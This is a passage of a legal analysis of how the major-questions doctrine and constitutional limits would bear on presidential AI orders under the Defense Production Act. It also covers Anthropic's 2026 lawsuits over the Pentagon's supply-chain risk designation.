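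The choice between Barrett's and Gorsuch's approaches matters in close cases. If a judge thinks the government's reading is the most natural one but the statute never mentions the power, the government should win under Barrett's approach and would probably lose under Gorsuch's. If the reading is possible but not the best one, the government loses under both, and after *Loper Bright* it would lose even without the doctrine. Barrett's version therefore adds fairly little to the current law on agencies, while Gorsuch's adds a separate requirement.

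The Court has not chosen between the two theories. Roberts' opinions cite both the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what Congress intended, so justices who support either theory can join them.

### Is the doctrine unprincipled?

Critics say that the Court invented the doctrine and applies it when it dislikes a policy. In *West Virginia*, Kagan wrote that such special rules seem to appear "magically" when the usual method of reading a statute would not give the majority the result it wants. She saw the doctrine as hostile to government agencies. Members of Congress often delegate broadly because they know they lack the expertise to settle a technical question or foresee new conditions. A court that later demands specific wording changes the terms on which Congress wrote the law.

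In the tariff case, Gorsuch cited much older cases to rebut the charge that the major-questions doctrine is new. In 1786, an English court heard a dispute over forks that the Company of Cutlers had seized as shoddy. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members, but the court held that confiscation was an extraordinary power that Parliament had to grant expressly. Around 1900, American courts required railroad commissions to show similarly clear authority. Gorsuch argued that the principle received less attention under *Chevron* and that the modern cases return to it.

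Barrett was not fully persuaded. She read the railroad cases as attempts to work out what the legislature meant, and she did not think that rules about private corporations showed that the Supreme Court had adopted a special test for Congress. The history makes it hard to argue that the idea is new, but it gives weaker support to the strict version that Gorsuch favors.

The votes give some support to the charge that the doctrine is used selectively. In the eviction, workplace vaccine, power plant and student-loan cases, the same six justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, ruled against policies of Democratic administrations. The justices appointed by Democrats dissented every time. The tariff ruling is some evidence against the charge, because Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine against a Republican president's central economic policy. They are the only current justices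 who ruled against the government in all five cases.

The other justices have had to explain why tariffs are different. Gorsuch accused Kagan's group of reading broad words generously in the earlier cases and narrowly in this one, while using the doctrine's ideas and calling them "context". Kagan replied that her method had not changed and that statutes differ. Kavanaugh maintained that the tariffs had a historical basis that the earlier policies lacked. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but a test does not constrain judges much when careful judges can apply it to the same facts and reach opposite results.

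Gorsuch answered the charge of hostility to agencies by arguing that the doctrine is "pro-Congress" because it keeps major decisions with elected legislators. That argument is persuasive when Congress never considered the power in question. It is less persuasive when Congress deliberately wrote a broad law for emergencies it could not predict, because it may have been impossible for Congress to name the power in advance.

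The doctrine's vague threshold is still the best argument against it. A company or agency can estimate what a rule will cost but cannot know in advance whether a judge will call it major. The Fifth Circuit, for example, treated nuclear waste storage as a major question in *Texas v. NRC*.

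## Whether the doctrine would stop a presidential AI order

Nobody can predict which powers a judge will call major, so government lawyers defending an AI order would first argue that the major-questions doctrine does not apply. They could say that it restrains agencies and not presidents, that it does not cover emergency statutes, or that it does not cover national security. The first two arguments have become weak, but the third is unresolved and matters a good deal for a law such as the Defense Production Act.

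### The contractor orders

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to presidents, in cases over two orders that President Biden signed in 2021. One required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, and the other set a $15 minimum wage for those workers. Both relied on a 1949 law on government purchasing, which lets presidents issue the directives they consider necessary to carry it out. The law's stated purpose is an economical and efficient purchasing system, and the administration argued that healthier and better-paid workers would do the government's work more efficiently. Contractors employ about a fifth of the American workforce, so a broad reading of the law would give presidents a great deal of power.

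| Federal appeals court | Order | Result | Treatment of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, August 2022 | Vaccine | Against the president | The lead opinion relied on it |
| Fifth Circuit, December 2022 | Vaccine | Against the president | Applied it to the president |
| Sixth Circuit, January 2023 | Vaccine | Against the president | Relied mainly on the statute's text |
| Ninth Circuit, April 2023 | Vaccine | For the president | Held that it does not cover a president's own actions |
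| Tenth Circuit, April 2024 | Wage | For the president | Found no major question |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2024 | Wage | Against the president | Relied on the statute's text |
| Fifth Circuit, February 2025 | Wage | For the president | Distinguished its vaccine ruling |

The Fifth Circuit saw no reason to treat a grant of power to the president differently from a grant to an agency. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the doctrine guards against unaccountable agencies, whereas voters can hold a president responsible. Biden revoked the vaccine requirement in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision as moot that December, so the decision is no longer precedent. The other three vaccine rulings still stand, but they decided only whether to block the order while the lawsuits continued.

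The wage order did better in court because it was more familiar. President Obama had set a minimum wage for contractors in 2014, and pay is an ordinary contract term, whereas a vaccination lasts after the worker goes home. The Ninth Circuit still rejected the wage order. It reasoned, as the Sixth Circuit had about vaccines, that a law's statement of purpose does not itself grant power. In January 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision. President Trump revoked the wage order two months later, so the courts may never resolve the conflict between the circuits.

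The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 has largely superseded the debate over whether the major-questions doctrine applies to presidents. Six justices applied the doctrine to President Trump's orders, though three of them thought the orders satisfied it. The remaining three justices on the Court do not accept the doctrine for anyone. No justice proposed an exemption for presidents as such.

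In Justice Gorsuch's view, the doctrine protects Congress's lawmaking power, so it does not apply when a president uses only powers granted directly by the Constitution, and it may apply with less force where the two branches' powers overlap. An AI order that relied on a statute to command a private laboratory would seldom fall into either category. Even a court that exempted presidents from the doctrine would have to consider the Commerce Department's role, because the department would normally turn the order into a rule.

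### Emergency statutes

The government argued in the tariff case that judges should read emergency laws broadly because Congress, unable to predict emergencies, writes them broadly. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the plurality, rejected this argument. He noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the economic powers act were still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. If declaring an emergency removed the need for clear authorization, a president could avoid that requirement at will.

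Only three justices joined that passage, but a majority of the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in the 2023 student-loan case. The eviction and workplace vaccine rulings also concerned pandemic measures. Lower courts therefore have good reason to apply the doctrine to an emergency statute, whatever weight they give the tariff plurality.

Gorsuch found the same idea in old cases on agents who act for an owner. In 1841 an English court held that a mine manager who had borrowed money on the owners' credit had no power to do so without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. The comparison fits an AI order because even a good reason for borrowing would not have given the manager that power.

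Kavanaugh's discussion of novelty contains the best counterargument. A president may not have used an emergency power for decades because no emergency called for it, and Kavanaugh did not think Congress meant such powers to lapse through disuse. This argument helps the government most where the statute names the power. Section 606(d) of the Communications Act expressly lets the president close wire facilities during a proclaimed threat of war, so 80 years without using it against a data center's outside lines would prove little. The argument helps much less where novelty is evidence that the words never had the meaning the government now gives them.

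### National security

Kavanaugh had set out his view on national security eight months before the tariff ruling, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a U.S. Supreme Court case decided in June 2025 about the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. In a concurring opinion that no other justice joined, he wrote that the major-questions doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in national security or foreign policy, where he thought Congress usually means to give the president "substantial authority and flexibility". The New Republic observed the following month that this amounted to an argument against using the doctrine to limit Trump's tariffs.

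Kavanaugh gave two examples in the tariff case. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Court held in 2004 that this covered the military detention of an American citizen in the United States, though the law did not mention detention. In 1981, the Court had allowed President Reagan to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, while acknowledging that no statute specifically authorized it. Kavanaugh believed the Court would almost certainly have decided both cases differently under the major-questions doctrine.

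Gorsuch answered that in each case the president had some constitutional power of his own, over the conduct of a war or settlements with foreign governments. The government had conceded that presidents have no such power over peacetime tariffs. Roberts also confined himself to tariffs and left open the rule for other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

Commentators disagree. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) agreed with Kavanaugh that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs, noting that early Congresses often delegated power over foreign commerce. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) works through the consequences of Gorsuch's approach, which depends on whether a president would have any authority left without the statute. On that test, restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies are vulnerable,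 because the Constitution gives presidents no evident power over where citizens invest and no president had used the economic powers act in that way before Biden imposed them in 2023. Controls on chips with military uses are safer, and the review of foreign takeovers under section 721 of the DPA is safer still, because it requires a finding about a specific transaction and has a plausible connection to defense.

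These examples all involve foreigners or foreign countries. Kavanaugh's sources are less helpful to the government when the order is to an American laboratory about a model it is training in Iowa. He relied on Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case, in which Jackson distinguished grants of power over external affairs from grants over internal affairs and said that strict limits apply to internal grants. The steel mills were domestic businesses with an urgent military purpose, and Jackson still voted against the president. Kavanaugh's phrase "national security" is broad enough to cover AI orders, but he has not had to decide whether it covers the regulation of a domestic industry.

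The government also can't count on all three tariff dissenters. One of them, Justice Thomas, wrote separately that Congress may freely delegate most of its powers, but not the power to set rules for taking away life, liberty or property. He would have upheld the tariffs partly because he regards importing as a privilege. A stopping order aimed at a company's use of its own computers and backed by a prison sentence looks much more like a rule he thinks Congress must write itself.

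Kavanaugh doubted that the plurality's reasoning binds lower courts. When no opinion has a majority, they normally look for the narrowest ground that supports the result, and the three justices who supplied the other votes did not use the doctrine. By his count, six justices would not apply it to foreign affairs, three because they reject it everywhere and three because they would exempt that field. He called the question at least open. That seems right, but the count is a weaker guide to an AI case than it appears, because the three who reject the doctrine still read statutes in context, and that was enough for the government to lose the tariff case.

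### Mobilization under the Defense Production Act

No court appears to have used the doctrine to uphold or strike down a DPA order. Judges could consider it in California's suit over the Sable Offshore order. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025), an article in the National Defense University's journal by a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, quotes a description of the case law on the Act as "near non-existent". The pandemic added little case law because companies mostly cooperated.

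Ward imagines a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The president orders the largest defense contractors to build new weapons ahead of older systems and some foreign orders. The contractors, who earn about 40% of their revenue abroad in this scenario, fear for their reputations with foreign customers and sue. Their suits survive the government's first attempts to have them dismissed, and the mobilization stalls. Litigation like this can stall a mobilization even if the government eventually wins.

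The scenario is a useful warning but a poor example of a major question, because the priorities power exists to put one military order ahead of another. A lawsuit would not suspend the order unless a judge issued an injunction, and section 707 would protect contractors that complied in the meantime.

Ward is more persuasive about the unfamiliar uses. The Act's general wording resembles the wording that failed in the eviction and student-loan cases, and a program to rebuild a whole industry could easily cost as much as the policies in those cases. Ward also doubts that a court would readily treat a multibillion-dollar command to an American company as a matter of foreign relations or national security. Ward proposes that the Pentagon tell Congress exactly how it would use the Act in a mobilization, and that Congress amend any wording that would not support those plans. The same approach would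 suit AI, since Congress could specify whether "allocate" includes halting a training run.

The DPA's wording gives the government an argument that it lacked in the tariff case. Section 101(a) lets the president allocate services to the extent the president "shall deem necessary or appropriate". When Roberts distinguished President Ford's oil fees, he noted that the oil law allowed such action "as he deems necessary", while the economic powers act has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Six justices joined that part of the opinion.

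However, the Court blocked student-debt cancellation even though the student-aid law used the words "deems necessary" too, and it blocked the eviction moratorium even though the disease-control law behind it left the choice of measures to an official's judgment. Roberts also relied on the oil law's mention of duties. Wording about discretion better supports a president's choice of how much of a granted power to use than a claim that Congress granted the power.

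### When the doctrine makes a difference

The doctrine changes a result only when the government would otherwise have won. As Kavanaugh emphasized in his dissent, the government's case has already failed if the claimed power falls outside the statute on an ordinary reading. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), administrative-law professor Ronald Levin doubts that the doctrine changed anything even in the tariff case, because nothing in Roberts' opinion suggests he would have upheld the tariffs without it. Levin also considers Justice Barrett's latest account of the doctrine so close to ordinary interpretation that her support for it has become nominal.

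Levin may underrate the doctrine as a tiebreaker. Several AI orders depend on possible but strained readings of the statutes, such as treating data-center capacity as a "service" that the president may withhold. A judge who doubts such a reading would find the doctrine a convenient reason to reject it. No court has ruled on such an order, so the four predictions that follow are judgments about what courts would probably do.

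### A reporting order under section 705

A company invoking the doctrine would mainly argue that if Commerce can demand safety-test results every quarter because AI matters to defense, it can impose permanent reporting duties on almost any industry, since almost every industry matters to defense in some way. The company would add that decades of one-off surveys never included a standing duty of this kind, and would quote the officials who linked the reports to safety standards. It could also cite bills in Congress that would create duties to report AI incidents, as evidence that members think existing law doesn't grant this power.

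The government has good answers to a major-questions challenge. Congress wrote section 705 broadly, and Commerce has collected information under it for decades, so an AI order would apply a familiar power to a new subject. Reporting would take each developer a few hundred hours a year, and a company that files its report could still train and sell what it likes. The pending bills are weak evidence that the power is missing, because Congress may accept that section 705 already allows a weaker duty and still want one with clearer terms and larger fines.

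The closest precedent is the healthcare vaccine rule of 2022, which was also new but fell within the department's existing work. A reporting order would probably survive the doctrine, and most judges would not reach the second step. The order would be at greater risk if Commerce used the answers to pressure companies into delaying a release, because it would then begin to look like a way to regulate them through a survey.

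### A testing order under the Defense Production Act

The government could defend the sample testing order's requirement to submit a model by combining section 705's power to inspect with a priority-rated contract for early access. That would at least use the Act's tools for their normal purposes. The government would have to defend the 60-day waiting period under the allocation power. It could argue that a short delay is a modest condition on a service that could damage the power grid. It might add that a president who can direct a company's whole output in a crisis must also be able to take the smaller step of postponing a sale.

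The majority in the tariff case rejected an argument of that form when it held that a tariff differs in kind from an import ban and is not just a milder version of one. Requiring a developer to get the government's permission before a sale likewise differs in kind from requiring it to sell to the government first. A priority contract would not cause the delay as a side effect either, because evaluation by a few dozen federal testers would use a trivial share of the developer's capacity.

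Cost alone might not make the order major. Suppose five developers each expect a new model to bring in $10 billion in its first year. A 60-day delay would postpone about $1.6 billion in revenue for each developer ($10 billion × 60 ÷ 365), or $8.2 billion in total. That is well below the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case, and the developers would recover some of it later. The breadth of the claimed power is the greater problem, because the same reading would let a president require approval for any product connected to defense.

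Rozenshtein calls using Title I against an AI company an "enormous escalation" from the 2023 reporting duty. Mark and Scher, who favor licensing frontier models, conclude that the major-questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law would require Congress to pass a new statute first. They are probably right about any order that includes the power to withhold approval. A court would most likely strike down the waiting period on an ordinary reading of the Act and cite the doctrine as a further reason. The inspection part might survive if the government could separate it from the rest.

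### A stopping order under allocations or section 606

An order to halt all large training runs is the easiest of the four to challenge. It would forbid production under a law that Congress passed to increase it, and no president has used the allocation power in that way. The order would also closely resemble the power plant case, because the president would be moving from deciding who gets computing first to deciding how much AI the country should develop.

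The government's strongest textual argument is that section 101(b) requires findings of scarcity for materials but not for services. Government lawyers would combine this with evidence that a particular kind of training is dangerous. But judges tend to be suspicious when the government finds a power to halt any service in the country in an omission from a 1991 amendment. The companies could also cite the *Consumers' Research* majority opinion, in which Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must give more guidance when a delegated power affects the entire economy. If the Act let a president stop any service whenever it seemed necessary, a court might ask whether Congress had given enough guidance, and would prefer a narrower reading that avoids the question.

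Section 606 explicitly provides for the "closing" of stations and facilities, so the government would not have to infer a power to shut things down from a word about distribution. In a proclaimed war or threat of war, an order to cut a data center's outside lines would probably satisfy even a strict version of the doctrine, because Congress named both the action and its object. Gorsuch's allowance for overlapping powers would also help a commander in chief during an actual war. Neither point supports an order to stop the chips from computing, which would require treating a data center as a radio device or its internal cables as part of interstate communication. The doctrine would count heavily against either reading.

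Courts would very probably reject a general stopping order under either statute. The government would have a better chance of defending an order against one facility in wartime than a national cap in peacetime, mainly because the order would use the statute more narrowly, and less because the danger would be greater.

### A supply order under Title I

The more a supply order departs from ordinary purchasing, the more vulnerable it is to the doctrine. If the Pentagon ordered faster access to a model that the developer already sells, the developer would have almost no major-questions argument. Congress clearly authorized such orders, agencies issue them constantly, and military purchasing is the Pentagon's normal work.

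The dispute over Claude's usage restrictions is a closer case. Rozenshtein notes that the doctrine supports the narrow reading of Title I, under which a company need not supply something it does not ordinarily make. He also notes that the DPA, unlike the statute in the tariff case, is openly a law for directing the economy. This favors the government, because Congress certainly authorized some compulsion and the only question is how much. The government could add that one contract with one company does not affect the national economy, and that the president has constitutional responsibilities for the armed forces but not for tariffs.

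Anthropic would reply that judges look beyond the single order to the power the government claims. A power to remove contract terms "upon such conditions" as the president chooses would let the Pentagon rewrite the terms of any product it buys. The political significance would also be obvious, since the disputed terms concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Jackson rejected the idea that a commander in chief may take over an industry because the military needs its output, which limits how much the Constitution can help the government.

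The company would have only a slight advantage on the usage restrictions, because the government's reading is new and a judge who doubted it could use the doctrine to reject it. The company should win more easily on forced retraining, because the government would be claiming for the first time that its power over contracts includes the power to redesign a product.

### How drafting changes the result

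An administration can considerably improve an order's chances in court before anyone sues. Suppose officials worry that new AI models will help attackers break into power systems, and they compare two drafts of an order under the Defense Production Act.

| | Broad draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
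| Duration | Until further notice | 12 months |
| Stated reason | AI will transform the economy and threatens humanity | Named cyber abilities endanger power systems that supply military bases |
| Duty | Wait for federal approval before release | Send existing cyber test results within 15 days of completing them |

Limiting the order to fewer companies reduces the cost and keeps small developers, who make sympathetic plaintiffs, out of the case. It does less to answer the objection about breadth, because judges also consider what the government's reading of the statute would allow it to do later.

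A fixed term also makes an order look less extraordinary, but it cannot supply a power that Congress did not grant. The appeals court that heard the tariff case before the Supreme Court objected that the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", which suggested that more limited ones might be lawful. But four of its judges said the statute allowed no tariffs at all, and the Supreme Court agreed with them. The majority did not accept President Nixon's 1971 tariff as evidence that the power existed, even though that tariff lasted less than five months and had an effective rate of only 4.8%. The Court had also blocked the eviction moratorium, which was temporary.

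An administration will want to justify urgent action by describing AI as the most important technology in history, but that description would make the major-questions doctrine more likely to apply. In the tariff case, the government's own claims about the stakes counted against it. A finding that a particular AI ability threatens a particular defense system would be more useful, because it connects the order to the statute and a court is more likely to defer to a finding of fact. Del Terzo similarly expects statutes that require specific findings to fare better than the economic powers act, which gives a president almost free choice of remedies once an emergency exists.

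Asking for data instead of approval makes the largest difference, because the narrow draft then uses section 705 for something close to its usual purpose, while the broad draft creates a licensing system that the DPA does not mention. An administration could also put a testing requirement into its own contracts and apply it only to models it buys. The wage cases suggest that courts tolerate such terms when they concern the work the government is paying for, but the vaccine cases suggest that courts become skeptical when the government uses a contract to regulate everything else the company does.

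The narrow draft would give officials time to warn power companies about a new method of attack if the developer finished its tests well before release. But the order would not stop a developer from sending its results on Monday and publishing the model on Tuesday.

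## Other legal limits and how an order reaches a court

Even a narrowly drafted reporting order would have to comply with the Constitution. The First Amendment limits what the government can force a developer to say or forbid it to publish. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes and to follow fair procedures. A company also needs a court that will hear its objections in time. Anthropic tested several of these limits in 2026 in two lawsuits over the same dispute, and has so far won in California and lost in Washington.

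### Compelled reports

Courts apply tests of different strictness to laws that affect speech. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a measure that does not burden much more speech than necessary. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a milder test for laws that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Such a law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

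Most of what the sample reporting order requires is factual, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Requiring opinions is legally riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because those parts forced the companies to take a position on contested subjects. A federal survey requiring a developer to report how it defines political bias would have the same problem.

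Confidentiality also helps the government. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's free-speech objection partly because the firm had to inform the regulator but not the public. Since section 705 protects confidential answers, a free-speech objection to an order to report facts is weak. A developer has a better argument against a surprise inspection. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) held that hotel owners must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest records before they face a penalty for refusing it.

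### Limits on publishing code and weights

Courts accept that computer code can express ideas, but they disagree about how much protection it deserves. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption code. It treated the requirement as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which courts distrust more than a penalty afterwards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to encryption code because code also makes a computer do things. A year later, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

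Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because a programmer can read source code to learn a method, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A developer could reply that researchers study weights, and that publishing them is the only way to share the whole model. No appeals court appears to have decided the point.

The level of scrutiny would probably depend on the government's reason for the secrecy order. A ban on weights that let a user break into computers concerns what the model does, which suggests intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on weights because the model explains how to make a pathogen concerns information, which suggests strict scrutiny. The government can win even under strict scrutiny, as it did before the trial judge in the Progressive case and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving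 expert advice to terrorist groups. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's predictions about Chinese data collection. But in both Supreme Court cases Congress had identified the threat and chosen the remedy, so a president relying on the DPA's general wording could not claim the same support.

### Orders about a model's output

A Pentagon order for faster access to an existing model would compel a sale, not speech. An order to retrain the model is harder to defend. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a social media company's choices about what to include in a feed as expression, much like a newspaper editor's. A developer makes comparable choices when it decides which requests its model should refuse. If courts accept the comparison, an order to make a model favor the government's opinions would face strict scrutiny and should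 fail.

Courts may not accept that an AI system's output is protected speech. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that the First Amendment might not protect content choices that a company leaves to an AI system. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

The government would have a further argument if only the military used the retrained model. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools turned away military recruiters, because nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the schools' own. An analyst on a classified network would not take a model's answer for Anthropic's opinion either. Courts would probably apply a less strict test to an order limited to the military version than to one that changed the public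 Claude.

### Compensation for weights and lost business

The government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) treated trade secrets as property, and *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) confirmed that the rule covers movable goods as well as land. An order to hand over weights would therefore probably be a taking, even if the developer kept a copy, because much of a secret's value comes from keeping others out.

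A takings claim rarely stops an order, because the remedy is normally money, which the developer would seek in the Court of Federal Claims. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost. If an agency copied a model worth $5 billion to its developer and used it only internally, the loss would be roughly the licence fee the agency would have paid, perhaps $200 million. If the agency gave the weights to rival companies, the loss could approach $5 billion.

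A developer that had to stop training would have a much weaker claim. In 1942 the War Production Board closed the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had not taken possession of the mines. That precedent would also weaken a claim by the owner of a data center that the president closed under section 606. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 60-day hold on a release almost certainly would not be.

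Customers are also unlikely to be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government owed nothing to a buyer who lost a valuable contract when it requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War. A business that lost computing time to a priority-rated order could likewise expect nothing from the government, and section 707 would protect the developer from the business's claim.

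### Notice to the company

A company is usually entitled to a hearing when an order names it, but not when it is simply one of many covered by a general rule, such as one requiring reports above a computing threshold. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The appeals court held that the company should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. In August 2026 the same court applied similar requirements in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which concerned a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

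In a real emergency, the government can act first and hear objections later. That exception might cover an order to halt a release planned for the next morning, but it would be hard to apply to a testing order that officials had spent months drafting.

### Whom to sue, and when

The usual route to court is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a final agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. The APA covers the Commerce Department but not the president, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that Congress would have to include the president expressly. A developer would therefore normally wait for Commerce's rule or demand and then sue the department. It would not have to break the rule and risk prosecution first, since courts will hear a case when a company must choose between costly compliance and a penalty.

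*Franklin* gives a president a reason to make the final decision personally. Suppose the president signs a stopping order that names five laboratories and leaves the department nothing to decide. The companies could still sue the officials who enforce it, as the steel companies sued Sawyer, but they could not rely on the APA's ban on arbitrary decisions. They would have to show that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond any power granted by law.

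Claims that an official exceeded statutory power, which lawyers call *ultra vires* claims, are hard to win without the APA. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a choice a statute leaves to the president's discretion. In the 2025 nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court compared such a claim against an agency to a "Hail Mary pass". The claim is stronger when the statute plainly does not grant the power used, as with a DPA order to replace a company's chief executive.

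The route to court also depends on the statute behind the order. Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures, but it requires a public comment period and keeps the APA's provisions on judicial review. The export-control statute excludes both the rulemaking procedures and APA review, so a company challenging controls like those of June 2026 would have to rely mainly on constitutional and *ultra vires* claims.

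National security concerns seldom keep a case out of court altogether. Judges defer to officials' predictions about danger, but less readily to their readings of a statute or the Constitution. A developer challenging an order would therefore do better to focus on whether the law allows it than on how dangerous the model is.

### Relief after Trump v. CASA

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not parties to a lawsuit. A judge can still give the plaintiffs complete relief. If a testing order covered 15 developers and one sued successfully, the other 14 would ordinarily still have to comply.

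The limit matters less for frontier AI than for citizenship, because 15 companies can easily join one lawsuit or sue through a trade association. They could also ask the court to vacate the department's rule under the APA, which would end it for everyone, though *CASA* did not decide whether the APA allows that remedy. Vacatur would not help against an order from the president alone.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

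On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3, under two statutes:

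- Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology.

A challenge under FASCSA goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while a challenge under section 3252 starts in a trial court. Anthropic therefore sued in both courts. Most of the dates for the Washington case come from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

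| Date in 2026 | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks all the measures before her | |
| April 8 | | Judges refuse to suspend the FASCSA designation but speed up the case |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
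| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | | The government opposes a rehearing |

The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. FASCSA refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority did not require a bad motive and counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation.

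The majority's reading is textually plausible, because "manipulate" can have a neutral meaning. But every supplier decides what its product will do, so this reading could make almost any design choice the Pentagon dislikes a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

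The courts also viewed the technology differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

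The courts' disagreement over free speech is harder to explain by statutory wording. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In the Pentagon memo behind the section 3252 designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the designation, he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. That refusal could plausibly explain removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop defense contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorized that attempt.

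Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect. The D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice afterwards, citing the Iran war, which began on February 28. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months weakens the claim of urgency.

In California, Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to ban its products across the government. Lin rejected this *ultra vires* claim under *Dalton* because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The company still obtained relief, but against the agencies, because the president was not a defendant. Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to vacatur of the designation and a permanent injunction, reasoning that vacatur alone would not reach the president's directive.

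As of early December 2026, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but the California injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in California after the injunction. The full D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the rehearing request. The government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

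If the September ruling stands, an administration that cannot legally compel a developer may still be able to punish it for refusing by excluding it from defense work. Government contractors would then have good reason to accept terms that the DPA could not impose.

### Why companies rarely sue

Anthropic's losses began before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban quietly, by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Few developers could risk such losses in a dispute over a single contract term.

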